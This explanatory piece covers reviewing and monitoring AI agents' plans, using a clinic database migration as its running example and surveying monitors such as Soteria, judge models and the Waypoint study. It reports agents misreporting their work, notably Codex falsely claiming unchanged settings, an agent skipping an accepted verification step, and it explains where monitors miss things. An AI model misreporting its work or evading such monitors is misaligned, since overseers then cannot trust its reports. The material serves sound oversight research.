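| Assumptions with the current state | The facts the plan relies on | A receptionist adds bookings after the copy | The reminder program, if nobody listed "nothing else uses `clinic_old`" |
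| Every action with standing limits | Nothing new for each task, once the limits exist | The agent writes to `clinic_old` | A permitted action done badly, such as a wrong time conversion |

Only the check that compares the agent's actions with the planned steps needs a long list of actions. The other checks need results, assumptions or limits, which a short plan can also include.

### Watching facts instead of actions

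Robotics researchers worked on this early. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, stored a robot's plan in a triangle table, which records the facts each step needs and the facts it supplies. From the table, a program can work out what must be true at each point for the rest of the plan to succeed. For the clinic's six-step plan, in one of its permitted orders, the result is:

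| Before this step | These facts must hold |
|---|---|
| Back up | The old database exists |
| Copy records | The old database and the backup exist |
| Notify staff | The records are in the new database; the backup exists |
| Switch website | The records are in the new database; the backup exists; staff know about the switch |
| Delete old database | The backup exists; the website uses the new database |
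| Clean up | The backup exists; the website uses the new database; the agent has deleted the old one |

After each action, the robot's control program looked for the latest step whose facts all held and continued from there. Suppose a disk fault destroys the backup just after the agent has notified the staff. Only the top row still holds, so the agent makes a new backup. The facts for the website switch then hold again, so the agent goes straight to that step without repeating the copy or the notification. If the manager had already told the staff, the agent would skip the notification. A monitor that compared actions with a numbered list would raise an alarm in both cases.

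A plan can also become a poor choice while all of these facts still hold. In *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998) proposed monitoring the reasons for a planner's choices, including its reasons for rejecting alternatives, so that it could respond to relevant changes without watching everything. Suppose the clinic's agent chose Sunday afternoon for the switch because nobody would be using the website. If the clinic opens that afternoon for a vaccination session, every fact in the table still holds, but the reason for the timing no longer does. A monitor can detect this only if the plan records the reason, which a reviewer would probably want to read anyway.

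Some current systems still use descriptions of preconditions and effects. *GenPlanX. Generation of Plans and Execution* (Borrajo, Canonaco and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to interpret an office worker's request and a classical planner to write the plan. The system checks that each action completes and replans if one fails. People have to describe every available action in advance, which is practical for a fixed set of office tools but harder for an agent that can run any command.

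### What the log leaves out

A monitor usually works from a log of events, and someone has to decide what the log records. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an email, leaks a password and then sends a reply. If the log records only reading and sending, the run looks correct. The paper suggests that the system should instead forbid, by default, any action not listed as allowed.

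The same run can also pass or fail depending on how the software logs it. In another of their examples, an agent takes a shared resource and hands the work to a second agent. The log could show the first agent releasing the resource before the second one starts or after it finishes. If a rule forbids taking a resource that is still in use, only the later release counts as a violation.

One of the rules Barke and Murali list connects monitoring to approval by requiring every irreversible action to follow from an authorised plan. Under this rule, the clinic's plan has to name the deletions but does not have to list every file the agent will read.

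### Soteria: checking the plan, then each action

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, present a system that checks a plan before the agent acts and then checks each action. It checks them against an organisation's rules, and no person reviews the individual plans. It works in five stages:

1. *Write the rules.* A language model drafts formal rules from policy documents and descriptions of the tools, and people correct them. One airline rule is that for every cancellation there must be an earlier check, on the same reservation, showing that the passenger has not yet flown any of the flights.
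2. *Verify the plan.* The agent writes its plan as a small program with branches. A verifier tests whether every call meets the tool's preconditions, whether the plan can get stuck, and whether every path obeys the rules. If a test fails, the agent receives the reason and tries again, up to eight times. If it still has no fully verified plan, it uses the best partly verified one.
3. *Check each call.* Before the agent uses a tool, the monitor adds the proposed call to the log and tests the rules on the result. It blocks any call that would break one. After the call, it compares the result with the tool's description and stops the run if they conflict, because the verification relied on that description.
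4. *Recover.* After a block, the agent receives the reason and a flowchart of the remaining steps, so that it can look for another way forward.
5. *Check for unfinished duties.* Some rules require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. The monitor tests these at the end.

In one example, the agent plans to look up a reservation, confirm that the customer made it less than 24 hours ago, and cancel it. No path includes the check for flights already flown, so the verifier rejects the plan before the agent uses any tool.

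Soteria normally lets the agent depart from its verified plan as long as it obeys the rules. A strict mode allows only the actions that the plan permits at that point. Suppose a customer wants to cancel one reservation and look up another. If the agent tries to do the lookup just before the cancellation, strict mode blocks the lookup, even though it would be harmless.

The researchers tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6.

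| Tasks | No monitor | No monitor, counting only runs that broke no rule | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 64.0 | 52.0 | 88.0 |
| Retail service | 53.5 | 46.5 | 90.4 |
| Files, documents and terminal | 30.2 | 11.6 | 18.6 |

No model broke a rule in any run with Soteria. The monitor enforced the same rules that the researchers used for scoring, which makes this result less impressive. The researchers also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The score doesn't measure how often the agent did harm that no rule covered.

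On the file and document tasks, Opus completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without it, although more of them complied with the rules. In retail, much of the gain seems to have come from using the plan as an instruction. Without Soteria, Opus often gathered all the information and then passed the customer to a person. It made the expected change in only 57 percent of the tasks that needed one, compared with 100 percent with Soteria.

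He and colleagues also tested the system on the 50 airline tasks, adding one part at a time. GPT-5.4-mini broke rules 13 times with an unverified plan and 10 times with a verified one. Adding ready-made procedures brought the count to 12, and adding the monitor brought it to zero. For Gemini 3 Flash, the counts in the same order were 27, 24, 22 and zero. Verifying the plan did little by itself, probably in large part because the agent could still depart from it.

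Soteria's advantage over a simpler monitor may be small in some settings. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, it averaged 50.8 percent success over five runs, compared with 48.0 percent for AgentSpec, which checks actions against rules but doesn't verify a plan. The confidence intervals overlap. Soteria had only three planning retries in that comparison. With eight retries, it had reached 60 percent in a single run.

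### Language models as monitors

Formal rules can't easily test whether an agent "summarised the notes accurately". A language model can at least try to judge this, and it can read plans written in ordinary English.

*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* divides the job among several language-model judges, each of which checks a different aspect of the agent's goal, plan or actions. One checks whether the agent followed its plan. The researchers tested the judges on 59 runs of a web research agent, in which experts had marked 281 errors. Together, the judges found 95 percent of the errors, while a single general-purpose judge found at most 55 percent.

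The plan judge caught 58 of the 65 errors that human experts had classed as departures from the plan. Its precision was only 0.52, so about half of what it flagged was not in that class. The researchers suggest that the experts had missed some real departures. But the published figures are consistent with all the apparent false alarms being among the 281 marked errors, so the judge may mostly have flagged real errors of other kinds. In that case, the precision doesn't measure how often the judge would flag a run with no errors.

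The judges read completed runs, so these results only cover detection after the fact. The researchers also couldn't use the plan judge on two other agents because their logs contained no explicit plan.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *WHAT DID THE AGENT ACTUALLY DO?*, studied the broader task of finding decisions that a user would want to verify. Without using a language model, their method first groups each request in a record of the agent's work with the resulting actions and responses, and keeps links to the original log. A language model then selects what to report from these groups.

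They tested this on software projects with unstated requirements, on projects whose code contradicted the documentation but passed the existing tests, and on real programming sessions. The sessions with a decision worth reporting ended just before the user objected to it. Each test had 50 cases with something to report and 50 without. The table shows the percentage of each group that the monitor flagged, as correct detections / false alarms.

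| Model | Unstated requirements | Contradicted documentation | Real sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76 / 22 | 86 / 58 | 94 / 84 |
| Kimi K3 | 84 / 20 | 88 / 22 | 58 / 30 |
| GLM-5.3 | 80 / 16 | 76 / 12 | 54 / 16 |

Sorting the evidence improved detection in all nine combinations and reduced false alarms in eight. But GPT-5.6 Luna still flagged nearly every real session, and GLM-5.3 missed almost half of those it should have flagged. In practice, far fewer than half of all sessions may contain a decision worth reporting. If 50 in 1,000 did, GLM-5.3 would correctly flag 27 and wrongly flag 152, so about 15 percent of its alarms would be correct.

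Better logs would fix only some of the misses. When the monitors had to identify the specific decision in 100 real sessions, each of the three models failed in more than half. In every failure, the model had received text containing the relevant events. On the software projects, the models had received the evidence in roughly 70 to 80 percent of failures. They often received a description of the decision but failed to identify why it mattered, much as a person might read step 29 without thinking about the missing appointments.

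Most of these tests compared behaviour with requirements rather than with an approved plan. Sun and colleagues also built a review system that compares what Codex does with the plan, and they ran five research tasks with and without it. In one task, Codex had to compare two search methods on 24 problems. A Windows error forced it to run them differently, which changed how it generated random numbers. Without the review, Codex reported that it had kept the same settings. With the review, it found the change, restored the original method and ran the experiment again. A monitor that checked only for 24 problems and the right number of evaluations would have passed both runs. These are single runs of chosen cases, so they illustrate the idea but don't measure how well it works.

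An earlier proposal, *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*, would have a fresh instance of a language model review each plan before the agent acts. The reviewer would answer questions such as how the plan could fail and what its worst side effect might be. Because it would not have taken part in the planning, the agent's earlier reasoning would influence it less. It might still share the planner's blind spots. According to the proposal, such a review is not reliable enough for an agent to run unsupervised. The reviewer could question the deletion of the backup on Friday, but something else would have to check what the agent did on Sunday.

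### How granularity affects false alarms

A more detailed plan gives a monitor more to compare, and so more chances to raise an alarm about nothing. Suppose a monitor checks all thirty steps of the clinic's plan, and each has a 10 percent chance of a harmless deviation, such as using a different file name. The expected number of false alarms is

30 × 0.10 = 3 per run.

If the deviations are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent.

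Now suppose the monitor checks only five milestones: a backup that the clinic can restore, a complete copy, informed staff, a working website and the final deletion. The agent can reach each in many ways, so a harmless deviation is less likely to trigger an alarm. At 2 percent each, the expected number is

5 × 0.02 = 0.1 per run.

A company that moved databases for 100 clinics would get about 300 false alarms with the detailed plan and 10 with the milestones. If two of the 100 runs contained a harmful deviation, staff using the detailed plan would have to find two real alarms among about 300 false ones.

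However, the agent could reach all five milestones and still send patient data to an outside website on Saturday, so the monitor also has to check every action against the standing limits.

Limits can cause false alarms too, and the monitor tests them far more often. If the agent takes 200 actions and each has a 1 percent chance of wrongly triggering a limit, the clinic can expect two false alarms. To bring that down to 0.1, the chance per action has to be 0.05 percent. That is realistic for a limit that software can test exactly, such as which servers the agent may contact, but much less so for a language model asked whether each action "looks risky".

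The monitor also doesn't have to interrupt someone for every deviation from the plan. It could block an action that breaks a limit, stop the agent at a failed milestone, and only log a departure from a detailed step. The clinic could then keep the thirty steps as guidance for the agent without getting three false alarms.

### How long a plan can software verify?

Dantas and colleagues estimate that existing systems can verify plans of 5 to 30 actions. The clinic's long plan is at the upper end of that range, and a large programming task may take hundreds of actions. Longer plans are harder to verify because the number of situations a verifier has to consider can grow exponentially with the length of the plan.

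The estimate is rough. The survey's table cites a single study for it, and the survey gives seven of the field's nine main claims its lowest rating for certainty. Fixed workflows are much easier to check. One system checked workflow diagrams with up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, but it needs the whole diagram in advance, and most agents decide on some of their steps as they work. Monitors can follow an agent as it decides, but Dantas and colleagues found that the monitors' guarantees cover only single actions or short sequences.

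Coarse steps can make verification easier. Soteria can treat a ready-made procedure, such as cancelling a reservation, as one step with stated requirements and results. It verifies the procedure separately, then checks the larger plan without looking at the procedure's internal details. In the airline tests, using these procedures reduced the median plan from 11 states to 8, and 65 of 68 plans passed verification, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

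A verifier also needs a correct formal version of the task or rule, and language models often get the meaning wrong when they write one. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, 96 percent of GPT-4o's translations into a planning language were valid, but only 25 percent had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34 percent. These are older models, but the problem explains why people had to correct Soteria's rules. If the clinic meant "count all appointments" but the formal rule is "count the copied appointments", software can prove that a faulty plan obeys the rule.

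### What the reviewer no longer has to read

With monitoring, the plan can omit details that only show that the agent will stay within bounds. If the agent's account can't write to `clinic_old`, the plan doesn't need to list every command that reads from it. If software compares the two databases for every status, the manager doesn't have to approve creating an empty table or which copying tool the agent uses. The plan still has to name the deletions so that the monitor can check whether someone approved them.

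Someone has to review the rules instead, but one review can often cover many plans. Writing and checking Soteria's 24 airline rules took a few hours, and the system then applied them to every airline task. For a clinic that moves its database once, formal rules could take longer to write than a thirty-step plan takes to read. Restricted accounts and simple counts would give the clinic much of the benefit for less work.

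A line can also be worth adding to the plan because a monitor can check it, even if the reviewer can't. Suppose the agent writes, "Nothing else uses `clinic_old`." The manager may not know whether this is true, but a monitor can check the database's connection log before the deletion. If the reminder program connected on Saturday to look up Monday's appointments, the log will include that connection.

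## Which parts of a plan should be detailed?

Some parts of a plan need more detail than others. The clinic's four-line plan left out which appointments the agent would copy, while the thirty-step plan had a separate line for creating an empty table. One proposal is to be specific about steps that the agent will take soon, that are hard to undo, or that depend on something only the reviewer knows, and to describe the rest in general terms.

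A rough calculation shows why these properties matter. Showing a detail to the reviewer is worth their time if

*s* × *p* × *g* × *L* > *c*,

where

- *s* is the chance that the agent will still carry out the step as written when it gets there
- *p* is the chance that the detail is wrong
- *g* is the chance that seeing the detail leads the reviewer to catch the mistake
- *L* is the time the mistake would cost
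- *c* is the time it takes to read the detail.

Near-term steps have a high *s*, steps that depend on the reviewer's own knowledge have a high *g*, and steps that are hard to undo have a high *L*.

Step 13 of the long plan copies only the booked and attended appointments. Suppose *s* is 0.9, *p* is 0.05, *g* is 0.5, and the clinic would need 20 hours (1,200 minutes) to reconstruct the missing records. Showing the rule is then worth 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 1,200 = 27 minutes of the manager's time, and reading it takes a few seconds. Now suppose the line about the empty table has a 1 percent chance of a mistake that takes ten minutes to fix. With the same *s* and *g*, showing that line is worth less than three seconds.

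These numbers are only illustrative. The formula treats each line separately, so it undervalues lines that matter in combination, such as step 13 and step 29, which deletes the backup. A plan can help with this by listing in one place which copies of the records will exist at each point.

The closest test of uneven detail is the experiment that Felder and colleagues ran with Waypoint, their system for reviewing programming agents' plans.

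### Why Waypoint folds detail away

The researchers first interviewed ten people who used programming agents. Six said they skimmed plans, limited their reading time or simply accepted them. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line, and another would read at most one page. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect it later. One of these five thought that reading a section they had skipped would have saved them half an hour during deployment.

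People often checked whether the agent had understood their request, but paid less attention to whether its proposal would work. One person said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head", where no agent could find them. Another had got into the habit of pressing Enter after repeated requests for confirmation.

Waypoint tells the agent to keep the parts that need a person's judgement in view:

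- *Scope:* the expected result, what the plan leaves out, which code and documents the agent inspected, and which sources it couldn't reach.
- *Assumptions:* each one with its support, which may be evidence in the code, a named outside source, a check the agent will run later, or nothing at all. If the agent has no evidence and plans no check, it must describe what happens if the assumption is false.
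- *Decisions:* choices that are new or depart from convention, with the agent's reasons and the alternatives it rejected.
- *Acceptance checks:* yes-or-no tests at the end of each phase. If the agent can run a test, the plan names the command and the expected result. Only a person can complete a check that needs human judgement, such as one on visual layout.

Lists of edits, commands and code go into blocks that the reviewer can expand, and the agent reads all of it. This avoids a problem in the experiment with everyday tasks, where people could delete a line as clutter when the agent needed it.

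Before submitting the plan, the agent rereads it once to find unstated assumptions, and again to collapse details that only the agent needs. The reviewer can then comment on any passage, edit the text, add checks, or reject an assumption or decision. Anything the reviewer doesn't reject counts as accepted, so they don't have to confirm each item, but they may accept assumptions they never read.

The agent also chooses which details to collapse. If the clinic's agent treats cancelled appointments as unimportant, it may collapse the list of statuses as a technical detail, which would hide the mistake from reviewers. A fixed rule would be safer, such as requiring every plan to show which data a step will leave out, delete or send elsewhere.

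### What reviewers did with the extra structure

Sixteen developers each planned two features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager that none of them knew. The features were a trash folder from which users could restore bookmarks and a way to reorder and pin bookmarks in a list. Each developer planned one feature with Waypoint and the other with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. They stopped planning when they believed the agent could build the feature reliably by itself.

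Reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes with the ordinary plan modes, including agents' revision time. The researchers split people's comments into individual requests and sorted them by purpose.

| What people asked for or did | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, acceptance checks or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| A change to what the software should do | 15 | 7 |
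| A particular way of building it | 6 | 7 |
| An answer to a question | 17 | 11 |
| More detail on something in the plan | 8 | 3 |
| A change to the plan's presentation | 7 | 12 |
| A change to how the agent was working | 2 | 8 |
| Approval of a particular part | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 83 | 54 |

People made 35 requests about tests or the software's behaviour with Waypoint and 13 without it, but they also spent more than twice as long with it. These requests came about once every 8 minutes with Waypoint and once every 10 minutes without it, so Waypoint may have helped mainly by getting people to review for longer.

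After each session, people took a short quiz on what they remembered about the code and their plan, and rated how well they understood what the plan would change and why. Neither the quiz scores nor the ratings differed significantly between the Waypoint plan and the ordinary plan. But people were more willing to let the agent carry out the Waypoint plan without further changes, rating their willingness 3.88 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.38 for the ordinary plan.

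This extra confidence may have been justified. Two of the three quiz questions were about the code in general, and people can judge whether evidence supports an assumption without remembering how the whole program works. But people may have trusted the Waypoint plans because they looked thorough, just as others trusted an agent's answers when they saw green check marks beside them. The researchers planted no mistakes, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

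The developers were also unlikely to benefit much from the proposed list of assumptions. Most had five years' experience or less, and they had only just seen the code, so they knew little about the project beyond what was available to the agent. People reviewing plans for their own projects might find the list more useful.

### Did the agents keep to what people had added?

Agents then carried out all 32 plans without human help, and every result passed the tests for its feature. So did 16 attempts without a plan, so the tests were too easy to show whether either kind of plan helped. The tests also didn't cover what users see on screen, and one result from an ordinary plan passed even though the agent had stopped before building the web and mobile parts.

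Felder and colleagues therefore traced 51 of the requests in the accepted plans. Agents fulfilled 31 of 33 from the Waypoint plans (94 percent) and 11 of 18 from the ordinary plans (61 percent). One developer using an ordinary plan mode had asked the agent to compare the finished feature with every requirement. The accepted plan included this comparison, but the agent never made it.

Agents failed to fulfil seven requests from the ordinary plans and two from the Waypoint plans. Most of this difference concerns checks. Six of the seven requests were for tests, final verification or delivery in small stages.

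Waypoint also tells the agent to run each phase's checks after approval and record the evidence. That instruction alone could explain why more of the requested checks took place, even if the plan's layout had no effect. The two groups of requests also differed in size and content, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

Because of the extra checking, agents spent 21.7 minutes and $4.15 per feature with Waypoint, compared with 15.0 minutes and $3.29 without it. They added an average of 7.6 test cases instead of 3.3. Of the 210 acceptance checks in the Waypoint plans, agents could run 161 and marked all of those complete, leaving about three per plan for a person. The agents produced this evidence themselves, so a reviewer would still need an independent way to confirm it.

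### How other tools divide a plan

In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025), the programmer Armin Ronacher examined the prompt that Claude Code used in December 2025. Under that prompt, Claude Code had to write a single plan that was "concise enough to scan quickly, but detailed enough to execute effectively". The plan had to name the most important files and give the recommended approach without the alternatives. Waypoint's plans also serve both the reviewer and the agent, but they collapse part of the text and show the rejected alternatives.

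Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* advises engineers to ask for what a plan leaves out: what the change could break, which step is riskiest, and which options Claude rejected. They should then revise the plan until an engineer who hasn't seen the conversation could implement the change from the plan alone. The sample plan gives more detail on risks and proof than on the order of work. The order of work takes three short lines, while the section on risks gives another system's exact limit of 50 requests per second, and the section on proof gives the name of the test file and the number of cases it covers.

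Codex's plans also seem to have become more uneven in detail. An early 2026 prompt called for a plan that left the implementer no decisions. On 30 January 2026, *Plan mode prompt (#10238)* (Ibrahim, 2026) removed a requirement to list exact file paths, function names and variable names. The revised prompt called for a summary, the important changes, test cases and explicit assumptions. OpenAI may have changed it again since then.

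Other tools divide the plan by subject. JetBrains says its agent Junie has tabs for requirements, technical design, testing and delivery steps, with fewer sections for simple tasks. Salesforce lists context, goals, non-goals, approach and numbered tasks as parts of a plan. Cursor can settle some decisions before it writes the plan by asking the user questions.

Two more tools, Kiro and GitHub's Spec Kit, divide planning into stages. According to Felder and colleagues, the user reviews a specification before the agent writes a technical plan, then reviews that plan before the agent writes a task list. A reviewer can therefore object to the intended result before the agent has worked out any steps.

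Dividing a plan by subject or stage doesn't make a dangerous step stand out. In a numbered task list, deleting the clinic's backup could still be task 29 and look just like task 30, sending the summary email.

### Different readers want different amounts

A single level of detail is unlikely to suit everyone. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people who had never used agents try two commercial ones, Operator and Manus. Each person did two tasks, such as planning a holiday or making slides. Some wanted to see only the final result, while others wanted progress updates so they could supervise the work. Both groups had trouble reading the logs, because important events looked the same as everything else.

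The study covered reports of work in progress, and it recorded people's preferences without testing what helped them catch mistakes. Still, both groups had a problem that giving some parts more detail than others could reduce. Shome and colleagues recommend emphasising milestones and collapsing routine actions.

The holiday task also shows which details depend on the reviewer. Many people wanted to choose their own flights because their choice depended on frequent-flyer miles, stops and departure times in ways they found hard to explain. One person trusted the agent less because it never asked whether they wanted a room overlooking the pool or the plaza. A plan for this trip should specify the flight and the room, but doesn't need to describe how the agent will search for them.

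Folding a plan's details lets each reader choose how much to see, but some details should stay visible to everyone. For example, a manager who prefers short plans still needs to see that the agent will delete a backup.

### A dangerous step that lies far ahead

The proposal's advice conflicts for a step that is both far off and hard to undo. A mistake in deleting the clinic's backup would do serious harm, which is a reason to plan it in detail. But on Friday the agent doesn't know what it will find over the weekend, so any details it writes may be wrong by Sunday. If they have a 30 percent chance of still applying, reviewing them on Friday is worth less than a third as much as reviewing them just before the step runs.

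Waiting until Sunday to mention the deletion would be worse, because the manager could no longer ask for a second backup on Saturday or refuse the job over the deletion.

Dividing the review in two can resolve this. On Friday, the manager reviews the limits in the plan: what the agent may delete, what must be true first, which copies must remain, and who decides. These limits can stay the same whatever the agent finds. Just before the deletion, the manager reviews the exact command, the evidence that the conditions hold, and a list of the copies that will be left.

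The manager must also be able to say no at that point. If the server is too full to keep both databases, or the contract for the old one ends on Sunday night, refusing may no longer be practical. The agent should check on Friday that the clinic can wait.

Current tools can force the later review if someone sets them up to. In Claude Code, users can write a rule that makes the agent ask before certain actions, and Anthropic states that the rule still applies when a second model is approving routine actions. OpenAI states that Codex always asks before an action that a connected app or outside tool has labelled destructive, but this protection depends on the tool labelling the action.

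Other settings make an unnoticed deletion easier. When Claude Code accepts edits automatically, it also lets the agent delete files in its working folder without asking for approval. If the clinic stored its backup there, the agent might be able to carry out step 29 without asking.

A prompt that shows only a command gives the manager little to review, and it may appear when they are tired. In the study by He and colleagues where people could split and merge steps, 10 of 13 participants inspected the plan thoroughly before running it. Later in the sessions, participants became less careful and accepted plausible results without checking them, so the final review should be short.

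### The clinic's plan with mixed detail

Suppose the agent looks at the old database on Friday and finds appointments with five statuses. It could start its plan like this:

- *Result:* on Monday morning, the booking website uses `clinic_new`, which contains every appointment from `clinic_old`.
- *Limits:* patient data stays on the clinic's servers. The agent changes and deletes nothing in `clinic_old` or `/backup` without the manager's approval, except to create the new backup.
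- *Assumption with evidence:* `clinic_old` stores local time. Three appointments match the paper diary.
- *Assumption without evidence:* no other program uses `clinic_old`. The agent can't inspect the clinic's other computers. If this is wrong, a program may stop working or use outdated appointments.
- *Decision:* copy all five statuses, including cancelled and missed appointments. The agent rejected copying only booked and attended ones, because the clinic may need the others when a patient disputes a bill.
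- *Room to wait:* the server can hold both databases and the backup for at least a month.

The steps follow, each with only as much detail as the manager needs.

| Step | Level of detail | Reason | Acceptance check | Return to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up `clinic_old` to `/backup` | Fine | It comes first, and any recovery depends on it | The agent restores the backup to a test database, and the counts match for every table | If the check fails |
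| 2. Copy all appointments to `clinic_new`, with start times in UTC | Fine for the records and times, coarse for the method | The clinic knows which records it needs, and the agent can repeat a bad copy | The counts match for each status, and a receptionist finds 30 random appointments at the right time in the diary | Saturday evening, with the results and a list of programs that have connected to `clinic_old` |
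| 3. Tell staff about the switch | Exact wording, open timing | The agent can't unsend a message, but any time before the switch will do | The message has gone to everyone on the staff list | If it can't reach someone |
| 4. Switch the booking website | Coarse, with a way back | The agent will know more after the copy, and can easily switch back until patients make new bookings | A test booking appears in `clinic_new`, and the agent can cancel it | If the test fails, after switching back |
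| 5. Delete `clinic_old` | Limits now, exact command later | A forgotten program may still need it | No other program has connected for a week, and the backup still restores | Always, at least a week after the switch |
| 6. Keep the backup | Exact | After step 5, it is the only copy of the original database | The backup is still in `/backup`, unchanged | Before anyone deletes it, with a new plan |

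The table definitions, account names and copying commands go into expandable blocks under the steps. The manager can ignore them, and a technician at the clinic can open them.

This plan makes sure the manager sees the choice of statuses and what will happen to the backup. It also prompts the manager to think about other programs that use the old database, and they may remember the text-message reminders. If they don't, the reminder program might still appear in Saturday's list of connections. But if that program runs only on weekdays, it won't be on the list, and patients who book after the switch will get no reminders until someone notices. The week's wait in step 5 gives the agent time to find the program before deleting the data it uses.
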